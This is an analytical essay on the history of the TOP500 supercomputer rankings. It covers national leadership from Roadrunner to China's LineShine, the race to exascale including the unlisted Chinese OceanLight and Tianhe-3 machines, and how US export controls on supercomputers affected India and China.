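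Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed one petaflop/s in June 2008. It paired conventional processors with advanced versions of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3 games console. The console chips served as accelerators, doing the heavy arithmetic and leaving the rest to the conventional processors. Six of the twelve machines that have led since then also used accelerators. Jaguar, at Oak Ridge, overtook Roadrunner without them in November 2009, on its third attempt. It had begun in 2005 as a 25-teraflop/s Cray machine and had grown about seventyfold. If the Earth Simulator led to any American turn in first place, it was probably Jaguar's, seven years later.

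### China's first leaders and the return of Japan

China first led in November 2010, with Tianhe-1A at the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, designed it, but the main chips were American. R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015) lists 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors. Nvidia had developed graphics processors for drawing images, but they also work well as accelerators because they carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. China reached the top quickly by buying the best chips available and doing the engineering needed to make thousands of them work together.

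China's Tianhe-1A held first place for only one TOP500 list. In June 2011 it lost the position to Japan's K computer, at the government-funded research institute RIKEN in Kobe, which scored 8.16 petaflop/s, more than three times Tianhe-1A's result. K's designers had planned to include vector processors as well, but NEC and Hitachi withdrew from the project in 2009. Fujitsu built the machine with 68,544 of its own processors and no accelerators, and an expanded version reached 10.51 petaflop/s in November 2011.

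Two American machines then each led one list. Sequoia, at Livermore, was descended from BlueGene/L and had almost 1.6 million cores. Titan, at Oak Ridge, had 18,688 nodes (the separate computers that make up the system), each with one AMD processor and one Nvidia graphics processor. The designs were very different, but their HPL scores were within 8% of each other, so neither approach had a decisive advantage on HPL at that point.

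Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with almost double Titan's score. The same Chinese university built it, this time with the Chinese company Inspur, and again used American chips: 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators. It led for three years with the same score. Sunway TaihuLight, in the Chinese city of Wuxi, replaced it in June 2016, a year after the United States restricted chip sales to Chinese supercomputing centres. TaihuLight was nearly three times as fast and used Chinese processors. The central government shared the cost of each machine with its host province and city.

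The United States had announced in November 2014 that it would build machines to overtake Tianhe-2. The faster one, Summit, was ready in June 2018. By then TaihuLight held first place, and Summit beat it by 31%. IBM built Summit for Oak Ridge, with two IBM processors and six Nvidia graphics processors in each node. The Nvidia chips probably also made it good at AI training, since it ranked first among the 2019 AI machines.

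Fugaku took first place for Japan in June 2020 with 415.5 petaflop/s, 2.8 times Summit's best score. RIKEN and Fujitsu had again designed a machine without accelerators. Each of the 48 cores in Fujitsu's A64FX chip operates on several numbers at a time, as the old vector processors did on a larger scale. The partners had kept an approach that American laboratories had given up, and it was enough to hold first place for four lists.

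### Sustained programmes or well-timed purchases?

One explanation for this record is that countries lead because they run national programmes that pay for one large machine after another. If that is the main reason, a country should often replace its own machine at the top. Another explanation is that first place goes to whichever country most recently made a very large purchase. In that case, the lead should be hard to keep, and a machine that beats the previous leader by a wider margin should stay first for longer.

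Eight of the 22 handovers stayed within one country. That may sound like evidence of persistence, but the United States accounts for 12 of the 23 reigns, and some of its machines would follow one another by luck. Japan has had seven reigns and China four. If the reigns came in random order, the expected number of handovers within a country would be

(12 × 11 + 7 × 6 + 4 × 3) ÷ 23 ≈ 8.1.

The record is almost exactly what chance would produce. Given how often each country leads, knowing which one leads now adds little to a prediction of which will lead next. With only 23 reigns, though, the test could easily miss a modest tendency for countries to keep first place.

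The size of the jumps also suggests that timing mattered. I compared 21 completed reigns, excluding the CM-5, which had no predecessor on the list, and LineShine, which still leads the TOP500. The 11 that began with a jump of 1.9 times or more lasted 4.3 lists on average, while the ten that began with a jump of 1.6 times or less lasted 1.8. The top score has doubled about every 16 months since 1993, and at that rate a fivefold lead should last roughly three years. The Earth Simulator's fivefold lead lasted almost two and a half years.

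Tianhe-2 started out 1.9 times as fast as the previous leader. At the usual rate of growth, that should have kept it in first place for about 15 months, but it led for 36. Its owners did nothing to raise its score in that time, but no other country finished a faster machine, and the United States was still years from finishing one. Timing also mattered for Tianhe-1A. If it had been ready seven months later, the K computer would have been three times as fast on the day both appeared, and China would not have led until 2013.

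The machines that took first place were bought by very few places, which is hard to explain by timing alone. All 12 American leaders were at Department of Energy laboratories, with four each at Livermore and Oak Ridge and two each at Los Alamos and Sandia. ASCI Red and BlueGene/L share the record of seven lists in first place, partly because of upgrades that required more spending after they first took the lead. Japan's last three leaders took first place nine years apart, in June 2002, June 2011 and June 2020. Each was a single enormous purchase that came out of a national project lasting years.

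Most plausibly, long programmes determine which countries can compete for first place, and the timing of their largest purchases determines which of them holds it on a given list. Which countries have led is therefore more useful to a forecaster than how many lists each has led. If BlueGene/L had been ready a year earlier, the count would be 40 lists for the United States and 15 for Japan, with no real difference in what either country could build.

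Europe has bought fast machines throughout this period, but none has ever led the TOP500 list. An IBM machine at Jülich in Germany came second in November 2007, with about a third of BlueGene/L's speed. JUPITER, now at the same centre, is Europe's fastest machine but ranks fifth, with 45% of LineShine's score. Regular buying can keep a region in the top ten for decades, but first place has also required a government to pay, at least once, for a machine larger than anyone else's.

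## Who won the race to exascale?

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine on the TOP500 to exceed one exaflop/s in June 2022. Two Chinese machines reportedly reached that speed in 2021, but their owners never submitted a result. The United States therefore won according to the TOP500, but it may not have built the first exascale machine. The evidence for the Chinese machines comes from outside the list and is much better for one than for the other.

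### Why an exaflop/s was hard to reach

Electricity was the biggest obstacle. TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that ranked first in 2016 and 2017, scored 93 petaflop/s and drew 15.3 megawatts, according to Dongarra's comparison. An exascale machine with the same efficiency would have drawn about 165 megawatts. Feldman (2018), in *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*, reported that the programmes in the United States, Japan and the European Union planned for 20 to 30 megawatts. China's goal was 30 gigaflop/s per watt, or about 33 megawatts for an exaflop/s. Depei Qian, the chief scientist of the Chinese programme, ranked energy efficiency as the hardest problem, ahead of programming and reliability.

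Memory bandwidth was another difficulty. Each node of OceanLight, one of the two unlisted Chinese machines, has a peak of 13.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second, according to the technical summary *New Sunway*. The node's memory delivers 307 billion bytes a second, or about 38 billion 64-bit numbers. To keep the processor from waiting, a program has to perform about 360 operations on every number it fetches. HPL can do this, but many simulations cannot. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) adapted a simulation of flow through turbines to the machine, and warned that memory bandwidth could limit the simulation's speed even after reductions in the amount of data to be moved.

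Large machines also break down more often because they have more parts. If each of 100,000 nodes fails once in ten years on average, some node will fail about every 53 minutes, while a full HPL run can take hours. Programs therefore save their progress at intervals and restart from the last saved point after a failure, which takes time and moves more data. Using fewer, more powerful nodes helps, though each has more parts that can fail. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, and OceanLight has more than 100,000.

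### Three programmes and their missed dates

In the United States, the Department of Energy started the Exascale Computing Project in 2016. The project paid for scientific software and for research by chip and computer makers, while three national laboratories ordered the machines. Argonne National Laboratory was supposed to have the first. It had ordered Aurora in 2015 as a 180-petaflop/s machine for 2018, but Intel cancelled the processor intended for it, and the department replaced the order with one for an exascale machine due in 2021. The Next Platform reported in 2021 that trouble with Intel's new accelerators had pushed Aurora back again, to late 2022 at the earliest, with acceptance in 2023. Part of the machine scored 585 petaflop/s in November 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. Aurora passed one exaflop/s on the June 2024 TOP500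 list.

The United States still took first place despite the delay, because the other two laboratories had chosen AMD's chips. Frontier was due to be installed at the end of 2021 and accepted in 2022, and it roughly met that schedule.

China also spread its risk by installing three different prototypes in 2018, each with 512 nodes and a peak of about 3.1 petaflop/s. The prototype from the computer maker Sugon used processors with a design licensed from AMD, which let scientists keep their existing software. The Tianhe prototype had a new Chinese processor that Feldman believed was based on Arm's instruction set. The Sunway prototype used two of TaihuLight's processors in each node and delivered 11 gigaflop/s per watt, so its engineers still had to nearly triple its efficiency.

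Qian aimed for a theoretical peak of one exaflop/s, which was easier than reaching that speed on the HPL benchmark, the goal in most other countries. The target date was 2020, according to TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*. Feldman doubted that China would meet it, because there was no intermediate machine between a 3-petaflop/s prototype and a system more than 300 times as fast. TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* reported that Yang Meihong, director of the supercomputing centre in Jinan, expected the full Sunway machine between mid-2020 and mid-2021.

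Europe pursued exascale through EuroHPC, founded in 2018. It first chose three sites for smaller machines and announced three exascale machines for 2022–2023, one with a European processor. When The Next Platform reviewed these plans in 2021, the European processor project had only just received its first 143 test chips.

| Plan | Planned date | First listed score above one exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
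| China's first exascale machine | 2020 | None until LineShine, June 2026 |
| Aurora (US) | 2021, later late 2022 | June 2024 |
| Frontier (US) | Installed late 2021, accepted 2022 | June 2022 |
| El Capitan (US) | Installed late 2022, accepted 2023 | November 2024 |
| Three EuroHPC machines | 2022–2023 | One so far: JUPITER, November 2025 |

Of the planned exascale machines, only Frontier was on time. By the end of 2023, only the United States had listed an exascale machine. Under the schedules announced as of 2018, China and Europe would have done so too.

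### The evidence for OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The Next Platform was the first to report on the Chinese machines, in October 2021, citing unnamed sources who said that two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had run Linpack that March. OceanLight succeeded TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3 followed Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. Both reportedly had a peak of about 1.3 exaflop/s and sustained about 1.05.

David Kahaner, the founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave more details at a supercomputing conference that November. According to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, he repeated the figures for OceanLight but credited Tianhe-3 with 1.3 exaflop/s on HPL and a peak of 1.7. He had learned of the Tianhe-3 result only two days earlier. Data Center Dynamics said the Tianhe-3 figures differed because the earlier ones came from an incomplete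 machine. The trade publication HPCwire said several sources had confirmed the main points. Nobody outside China can tell whether those sources were independent of The Next Platform's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Better evidence comes from scientists who used OceanLight and put their names to the results. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes using 107,520 of its nodes, with almost 42 million cores, to simulate a quantum computer running a random sequence of operations. In 2019, Google had claimed that its quantum processor, Sycamore, could do a task of this kind in 200 seconds and that the Summit supercomputer would need 10,000 years. Liu and colleagues did the Sycamore task in 304 seconds. On a larger circuit, their program sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision (32-bit arithmetic) and 4.4 exaflop/s in a mixture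 of 32-bit and 16-bit. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, the leading annual award in supercomputing.

None of these speeds is for 64-bit arithmetic. Many chips run 32-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 64-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* doubted the Linpack figures for both Chinese machines because one had supposedly sustained 1.05 exaflop/s at 64 bits but reached only 1.2 at 32 bits.

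The objection fails if OceanLight's processor is about equally fast at both precisions, and it appears to be. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the 64-bit peak of each node as 13.824 trillion operations a second. For the number of nodes that Liu and colleagues used, that comes to

13.824 × 10^12 × 107,520 ≈ 1.49 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

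Liu and colleagues put the 32-bit peak of the same nodes at 1.5 exaflop/s, almost the same figure. *New Sunway* also records a competing claim that the chip is twice as fast at 32 bits. If that were right, the 32-bit peak would be about 3 exaflop/s, and Liu and colleagues would have reached 40% of it, not the 80% they reported.

An HPL score of 1.05 exaflop/s would be 71% of the calculated 64-bit peak. TaihuLight, which used an earlier version of the same processor design, reached 74% of its own peak, so the reported score is about what would be expected from this hardware.

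That still doesn't prove that anyone ran HPL on OceanLight at that speed. Liu and colleagues had divided their problem into pieces that the nodes could work on separately, combining the results only at the end. HPL makes the nodes exchange data throughout, so it tests the network much harder. Aurora reached only 51% of its peak on HPL, and OceanLight needed about 67% of its own peak to pass one exaflop/s. Even so, OceanLight very probably met Qian's definition of an exascale machine in 2021, and more likely than not met the stricter HPL definition as well.

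Researchers have kept using the new Sunway. Semiconductor Engineering's *TopG500 Frontier Still on Top* found two Gordon Bell submissions in 2023 that relied on it, and the flame simulation followed in 2025. A hoax would have required several research groups to cooperate for four years.

The case for Tianhe-3 is much weaker. It rests mainly on The Next Platform's unnamed sources and Kahaner's second-hand figure. The machine's location is also unclear: Tom's Hardware, citing Kahaner's organisation, put it in Guangzhou, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* links it to the centre in Tianjin.

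Dongarra believes the Chinese machines are real and fast. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that China had computers faster than the American leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. His opinion is worth taking seriously because he knows many of the people involved, but he has no measurements to support it. *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* reported that he told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that the TOP500 had received no benchmark runs from either machine.

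China's domestic ranking of its 100 fastest computers doesn't settle the question either. The National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen said that LineShine was 4.5 times as fast as the top machine on the 2025 edition, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). That puts the 2025 leader at about 490 petaflop/s, less than half of OceanLight's reported score. But insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) notes that the domestic list leaves out powerful systems that are widely believed to be running, so a faster Chinese machine could still have existed.

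If the centres had submitted their reported scores, OceanLight would have led the June and November 2021 lists instead of Japan's Fugaku. Tianhe-3, at 1.3 exaflop/s, would have replaced Frontier at the top of all five lists that Frontier led, because Frontier scored below that speed on each of them. The United States would have led 33 lists, China 20 and Japan 15, compared with 38, 13 and 17 in the published record. If the OceanLight claim alone is true, China and Japan would have led 15 each, and the American total would not change.

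The unlisted machines matter more for judging how long a country can keep a lead. No other country listed an exascale machine until more than three years after the United States listed Frontier. But if China's OceanLight did pass one exaflop/s on HPL in March 2021, China was ahead, and the United States caught up in little more than a year.

All of this concerns 64-bit arithmetic. The race ended sooner at the lower precision that AI training uses, and the United States won it by a wide margin. A climate program that used deep learning sustained 1.13 exaflop/s on Summit in 2018, a result that Liu and colleagues list for comparison.

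### Why the centres stayed silent

The usual explanation is that China feared further American sanctions, because a high ranking would draw attention to a machine and the suppliers of its parts. An unnamed Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that the research centres had stopped sending data because relations with the United States were getting worse. According to Asia Financial's summary of the Wall Street Journal interview, Dongarra also said Beijing worried that boasting would provoke tougher measures.

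The Next Platform collected other theories from laboratory leaders in the United States, Japan and Europe. One was that China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, which in early 2021 looked likely to appear that November with a higher score. Another was that China wanted to devalue the ranking by refusing to compete.

Fear of holding the top spot only briefly can explain why China stayed silent in 2021, but not why five years passed before it listed an exascale machine. This explanation also fits poorly with an HPCwire report that Chinese centres provisionally entered two machines in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, and withdrew them before publication. Either would have beaten Summit, then the leader, by a wide margin.

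Fear of sanctions fits that withdrawal better, and it also fits the anonymous entries on China's domestic list, where owners often withhold their names. But it doesn't easily explain why Liu and colleagues named OceanLight's processor, described how it worked and gave their affiliation with the supercomputing centre in Wuxi. The United States had also added the centres and chip designers behind the two machines to the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign organisations, in April 2021, a month after the reported Linpack runs. By the time the paper appeared, there was little left to hide about who had built OceanLight. The centres seem to have been willing to publish science from the machine while avoiding a public contest with the United States, which would suit a government that wanted its scientists to get credit without attracting attention in Washington.

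### When did China stop submitting?

Published accounts give at least three different years for when China stopped submitting systems to the TOP500. insideHPC says that China stopped taking part in 2017. In *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, Harold (2026) dates the country's last Linpack submission to 2019. TechSpot (2026) says that Chinese institutions have been largely absent since 2023, and a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) called LineShine the country's first listing in three years, which also points to 2023.

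The year 2017 cannot be right for China as a whole. Sugon's prototype entered the list in 2018, and the two withdrawn machines show that leading centres were still preparing entries in 2019. The date may have arisen because 2017 was the last year a Chinese machine led the list before LineShine.

The other two dates probably describe different groups of owners. National centres stopped entering their fastest machines in about 2019, while companies and smaller institutions carried on for several more years. Hsiao, in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*, counts 134 Chinese systems in June 2023 and 62 in November 2024. Old machines drop off the list as faster ones enter, so a fall of more than half in 17 months suggests that Chinese owners had almost stopped entering replacements. The IREG Observatory's *Supercomputer ranking from Top 500* counts 63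 Chinese systems on the late-2024 list, none of them new. The relevant date for a study of leading state machines is therefore 2019.

### From El Capitan to LineShine

El Capitan replaced Frontier in first place. Livermore uses the machine mainly to simulate how American nuclear weapons age. El Capitan's AMD chips each combine a conventional processor and an accelerator in one package.

Germany's JUPITER became the first listed exascale machine outside the United States in November 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. It scored 1.000 exaflop/s, just meeting the exascale threshold. EuroHPC then had one of its three planned machines, which arrived about two years late and used American processors.

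LineShine overtook the three American machines and JUPITER in June 2026. The Associated Press (2026) described these five as the only publicly verified exascale computers in the world. TOP500 describes LineShine as the first Chinese leader since 2017, though some press reports wrongly called it China's first No. 1.

Kahaner said in 2021 that the centre in Shenzhen had planned a two-exaflop/s system from Sugon for 2022, but that Sugon had lost access to AMD's technology. According to Dongarra's report, development of LineShine's hardware began in 2023. The centre got a machine of the planned speed about four years late and with a different processor.

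That processor, the LX2, has 304 cores and runs at 1.55 gigahertz. The other four exascale machines all rely on accelerators, but LineShine has none. Its designers put circuits for matrix arithmetic, the main operation in both HPL and AI training, inside each core. *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), a report from Sun Yat-sen University, where chief designer Lu Yutong works, explains that this avoids the overhead of sending data between a processor and a separate accelerator.

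The LX2 also eases the memory problem that limited OceanLight. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory that delivers about 4 trillion bytes a second. To run at full speed, the processor must do about 120 operations on each 64-bit number it fetches, a third as many as OceanLight needs. The improvement applies only to data that fits in the fast memory, because each processor's other 256 gigabytes are slower. Even so, LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on HPL and 59 times as fast on HPCG, the test that depends on moving data.

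The power figures below come from Tom's Hardware. Dividing each machine's HPL score by its power gives the efficiency.

| Machine | Main processors | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LX2, maker undisclosed | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan | AMD | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier | AMD | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | Intel | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia | 15.8 | 63 |

Harold argues that China reached first place "with scale and electricity rather than efficiency". LineShine does draw more power than any of the others, but the criticism is a little harsh. It uses about 19 megawatts for each exaflop/s, slightly better than the 2018 goals of the American, Japanese and European programmes. It is 15% less efficient than El Capitan but twice as efficient as Aurora. TaihuLight achieved about 6 gigaflop/s per watt, so the efficiency of China's top machine has improved almost ninefold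 in ten years.

Scientists are evidently using LineShine for more than the HPL benchmark. Fourteen submissions for the 2026 Gordon Bell awards used the machine, and six of them became finalists. One searched 10 trillion compounds for possible drugs, running on 20,480 nodes for 22.6 hours, about five times as long as the HPL run. LineShine therefore has both a published HPL score and a body of scientific work as evidence, while OceanLight has only the scientific work.

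The least certain thing about LineShine is who made its processor. Harold, who writes for the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research, attributes it to Huawei. TOP500 calls it only a custom Chinese processor, and Dongarra's report says the manufacturer and fabrication process are not stated. The machine's software includes mathematical libraries that Huawei developed, which fits Harold's claim, but a centre could install those on another firm's Arm-based chips. Without knowing the process or the factory, outsiders can't estimate what share of the chips were usable or how quickly China could make enough for a second machine.

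## Did export controls on supercomputers hold rivals back?

The United States has restricted sales of supercomputers since the Cold War, at first to the Soviet bloc and later to other countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons. The restrictions delayed several foreign machines, one by as much as four years. India still built its own supercomputer, and China still took first place on the TOP500. Critics say the restrictions pushed both countries to develop theirs.

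An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles most licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. Some rules cover every machine above a certain speed, but these limits go out of date. Others, like the Entity List, cover particular buyers or uses, such as a weapons laboratory, but they depend on knowing who will really use the machine. A third kind covers components, so that a buyer cannot build a machine it is unable to buy whole, but these rules can also restrict goods that ordinary businesses need.

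### Selling a Cray to India

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries as well. In a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) call this the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers for non-proliferation purposes. Without Japan, American controls would have been easy to avoid, since a country that could not buy a supercomputer from Cray could have bought one from NEC.

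India soon tested the arrangement by seeking at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a Cray could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150, by which time six of the ten days had passed. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it for weapons. India also considered a Japanese model. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, but Washington soon complained that Japan had broken them.

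In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer, but a smaller one than India had requested. India had asked for the X-MP/24, which had two processors, and Washington offered the single-processor X-MP/14. The two governments signed an agreement for the $20 million sale that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A month later, a minister told India's upper house of parliament that the smaller model met the country's needs and had identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). Popular accounts nevertheless often say that the United States refused to sell. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which India set up to build its own machines, also states in *Supercomputing in India* that the sale "is denied".

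The machine came with strict conditions. Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray* that it stayed under direct American security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994. The safeguards had some effect. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the Cray for calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles.

Cray built a second supercomputer for India in about 1990, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but never delivered it. American officials argued for two years about safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. Auerbach (1993), in an article reprinted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, describes the machine sitting in Cray's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels removed. Nobody else wanted to buy it because its technology was 11 years old. The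 United States did not refuse either Cray sale outright, but India got a smaller machine than it wanted in the first case and gave up waiting in the second.

### PARAM

By then India had begun its own programme. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes this mainly to delays in getting the first Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could do the work themselves. The government decided on the programme in 1987 and founded C-DAC in August 1988, with 375 million rupees (about $12 million) for three years. In August 1991, after about 300 person-years of work, C-DAC delivered PARAM 8000, which linked 256 processors from the British company Inmos.

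Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported" for the supercomputer C-DAC built in India. The American controls covered fast machines, and each chip was slow, with a claimed peak of 4.25 megaflop/s (million operations per second). Linking 256 of them gave a peak of about one gigaflop/s. C-DAC then switched to a faster Intel chip, the i860. India could therefore build a supercomputer with American processors while it had trouble buying one from an American company.

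Auerbach wrote that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. That comparison probably uses peak speeds, which made parallel machines look faster than they were in practice. According to Patnaik, PARAM 8000 sustained only 100 to 200 megaflop/s in real applications, or 10–20% of its peak. Many scientific programs also needed rewriting before they could run on it, and C-DAC trained more than 200 scientists and engineers to use it.

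Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. PARAM, India's supercomputer, had 14 buyers by 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. It cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought the policy had been vindicated because India had been forced to make its own machine. He argued that India's ability to build a less powerful computer was no reason to sell it a more powerful one.

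Kjaer was counting sales, while Milhollin was comparing what India had with what it might have had. Milhollin's case is strongest for the early 1990s, when PARAM was far slower than the best Crays. India did not catch up later, either. C-DAC aimed to build a teraflop/s machine by 1998, but its first one, PARAM Padma, arrived in about 2003, some six years after ASCI Red. Kjaer's fear of lasting competition turned out to be exaggerated. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM installed a supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Science in 1994 and raised its speed about fourfold in 1997. The Commerce Department had licensed the original installation. Cray was also selling in India again by 1996.

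In the Bangalore case, an American company supplied the institute anyway, about two years after the Cray deal failed. If the aim was to keep a fast computer away from people who might design missiles, the dispute only delayed their access at that site by about two years.

### The rising speed limit

For most of the 1990s, American export rules measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula scored each computer mainly on its processors and took little account of how quickly its memory and network delivered data. Exporters could calculate the score without running the machine, which was convenient for licence forms, but the government had to keep raising the limit.

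In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to Iran, Iraq and a few other countries were practically forbidden. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military and weapons-related users. The following limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's report and from reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

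| Set or announced | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All third-tier buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All third-tier buyers |
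| January 2002 | 190,000 | All third-tier buyers |

The government raised the limit for civilian buyers in China 27-fold between 1996 and 2002. The top TOP500 score doubles about every 16 months, which would be a 23-fold increase over the same six years. By this rough comparison, the limit stayed about as far behind the world's fastest machine as it had been in 1996.

Ordinary computers were improving too, which made the old limits impossible to keep. New desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed an export licence for sale to civilians in China under the 1996 limit. Even the slowest of these desktops scored higher than the 958-MTOPS Cray that engineers had used to design the F-22, the most advanced American fighter. One Intel Itanium processor scored 6,500, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, the limit that President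 Bush announced in 2002.

Japan did not always agree with the United States on when to relax the controls. When the United States decided alone in 1993 to raise the limit in their joint agreement to 2,000 MTOPS, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. American agencies also disagreed with one another. In 1992 the State and Commerce Departments supported a $2 million Cray sale to China's weather service, while the Pentagon tried to block it (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

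### Could anyone control a computer?

The 1996 limits drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). *Building on the Basics* set out a way of testing whether speed limits still made sense. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, asks whether three premises still hold:

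1. Some important military problems need fast computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to use them.
3. Something about the machines makes control possible.

If any of these is false, a speed limit does no good. Suppose a weapons problem needs 10,000 MTOPS, but computers of 15,000 MTOPS are on sale everywhere. A limit below 15,000 can't be enforced, and a higher one would let rivals buy computers fast enough for the weapons problem. The limit has to be above the speed of computers that governments can no longer control and below the speed that important military work requires.

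Goodman and his co-authors judged in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that this threshold would rise to 7,000 by 1997. They considered a machine's size, price and ease of upgrading, how many units the maker had sold, and whether it sold them through dealers. They argued that after two years of open sales, old machines start changing hands and the maker may no longer know where they are.

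GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had little evidence for these numbers. The number of units at which machines became hard to track could be 200 or several thousand. The study also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, although the departments had asked for this. Its main author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if machines below 4,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable.

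GAO also checked whether China, Russia and India could get equivalent machines elsewhere, and found they mostly could not. American companies dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's own machines reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and observers thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West. The Commerce Department answered that "foreign availability" was an outdated Cold War idea and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind the second claim, the department did not provide any.

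Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reached a harsher conclusion: the system as a whole was ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters of easily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine sold to China was 28,000. A group in India, a third-tier country under the controls, had already built a cluster at a research centre in Bangalore. These findings supported a 1995 warning by Goodman and his co-authors that clustering would weaken the controls.

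A high score did not make a cluster as useful as a commercial supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without the manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. So even after controls on finished machines stopped limiting the theoretical speed a rival could reach, they could still make it use more time and skilled labour.

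Controls on buyers were hard to enforce. IBM's Russian subsidiary sent computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and the machine was returned to the United States in 1997. American inspectors could check that a computer was at its reported location, but they could not tell from an ordinary visit what it was calculating. China did not agree to these visits until 1998. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections.

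Several expert reviews around 2001 wanted to abandon MTOPS. One suggestion was to control the fast network equipment that joins computers into clusters, but much of it was cheap and available from other countries. In 2006 the United States switched to weighted teraflops, which counts 64-bit arithmetic and adjusts for the type of processor. The full title of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) says that the justification for this change does not fully meet the legal requirements. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) had made a similar complaint about the 190,000 MTOPS limit.

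The government had meanwhile relaxed its controls on components. From January 2003, American companies could sell general-purpose microprocessors to civilian buyers in China without a licence, though military users still needed one. China could then buy the thousands of American chips used in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. This distinction was hard to apply to these machines because their designers were military but the centres that housed them also did civilian science.

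### From machines to chips, 2015 to 2026

The United States began restricting the supply of chips to Chinese supercomputers in August 2014, when the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply several of them. The department then rejected the application, a decision that became public in April 2015. In February 2015 it also put the National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List, saying it believed that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 had been used in work on nuclear explosives.

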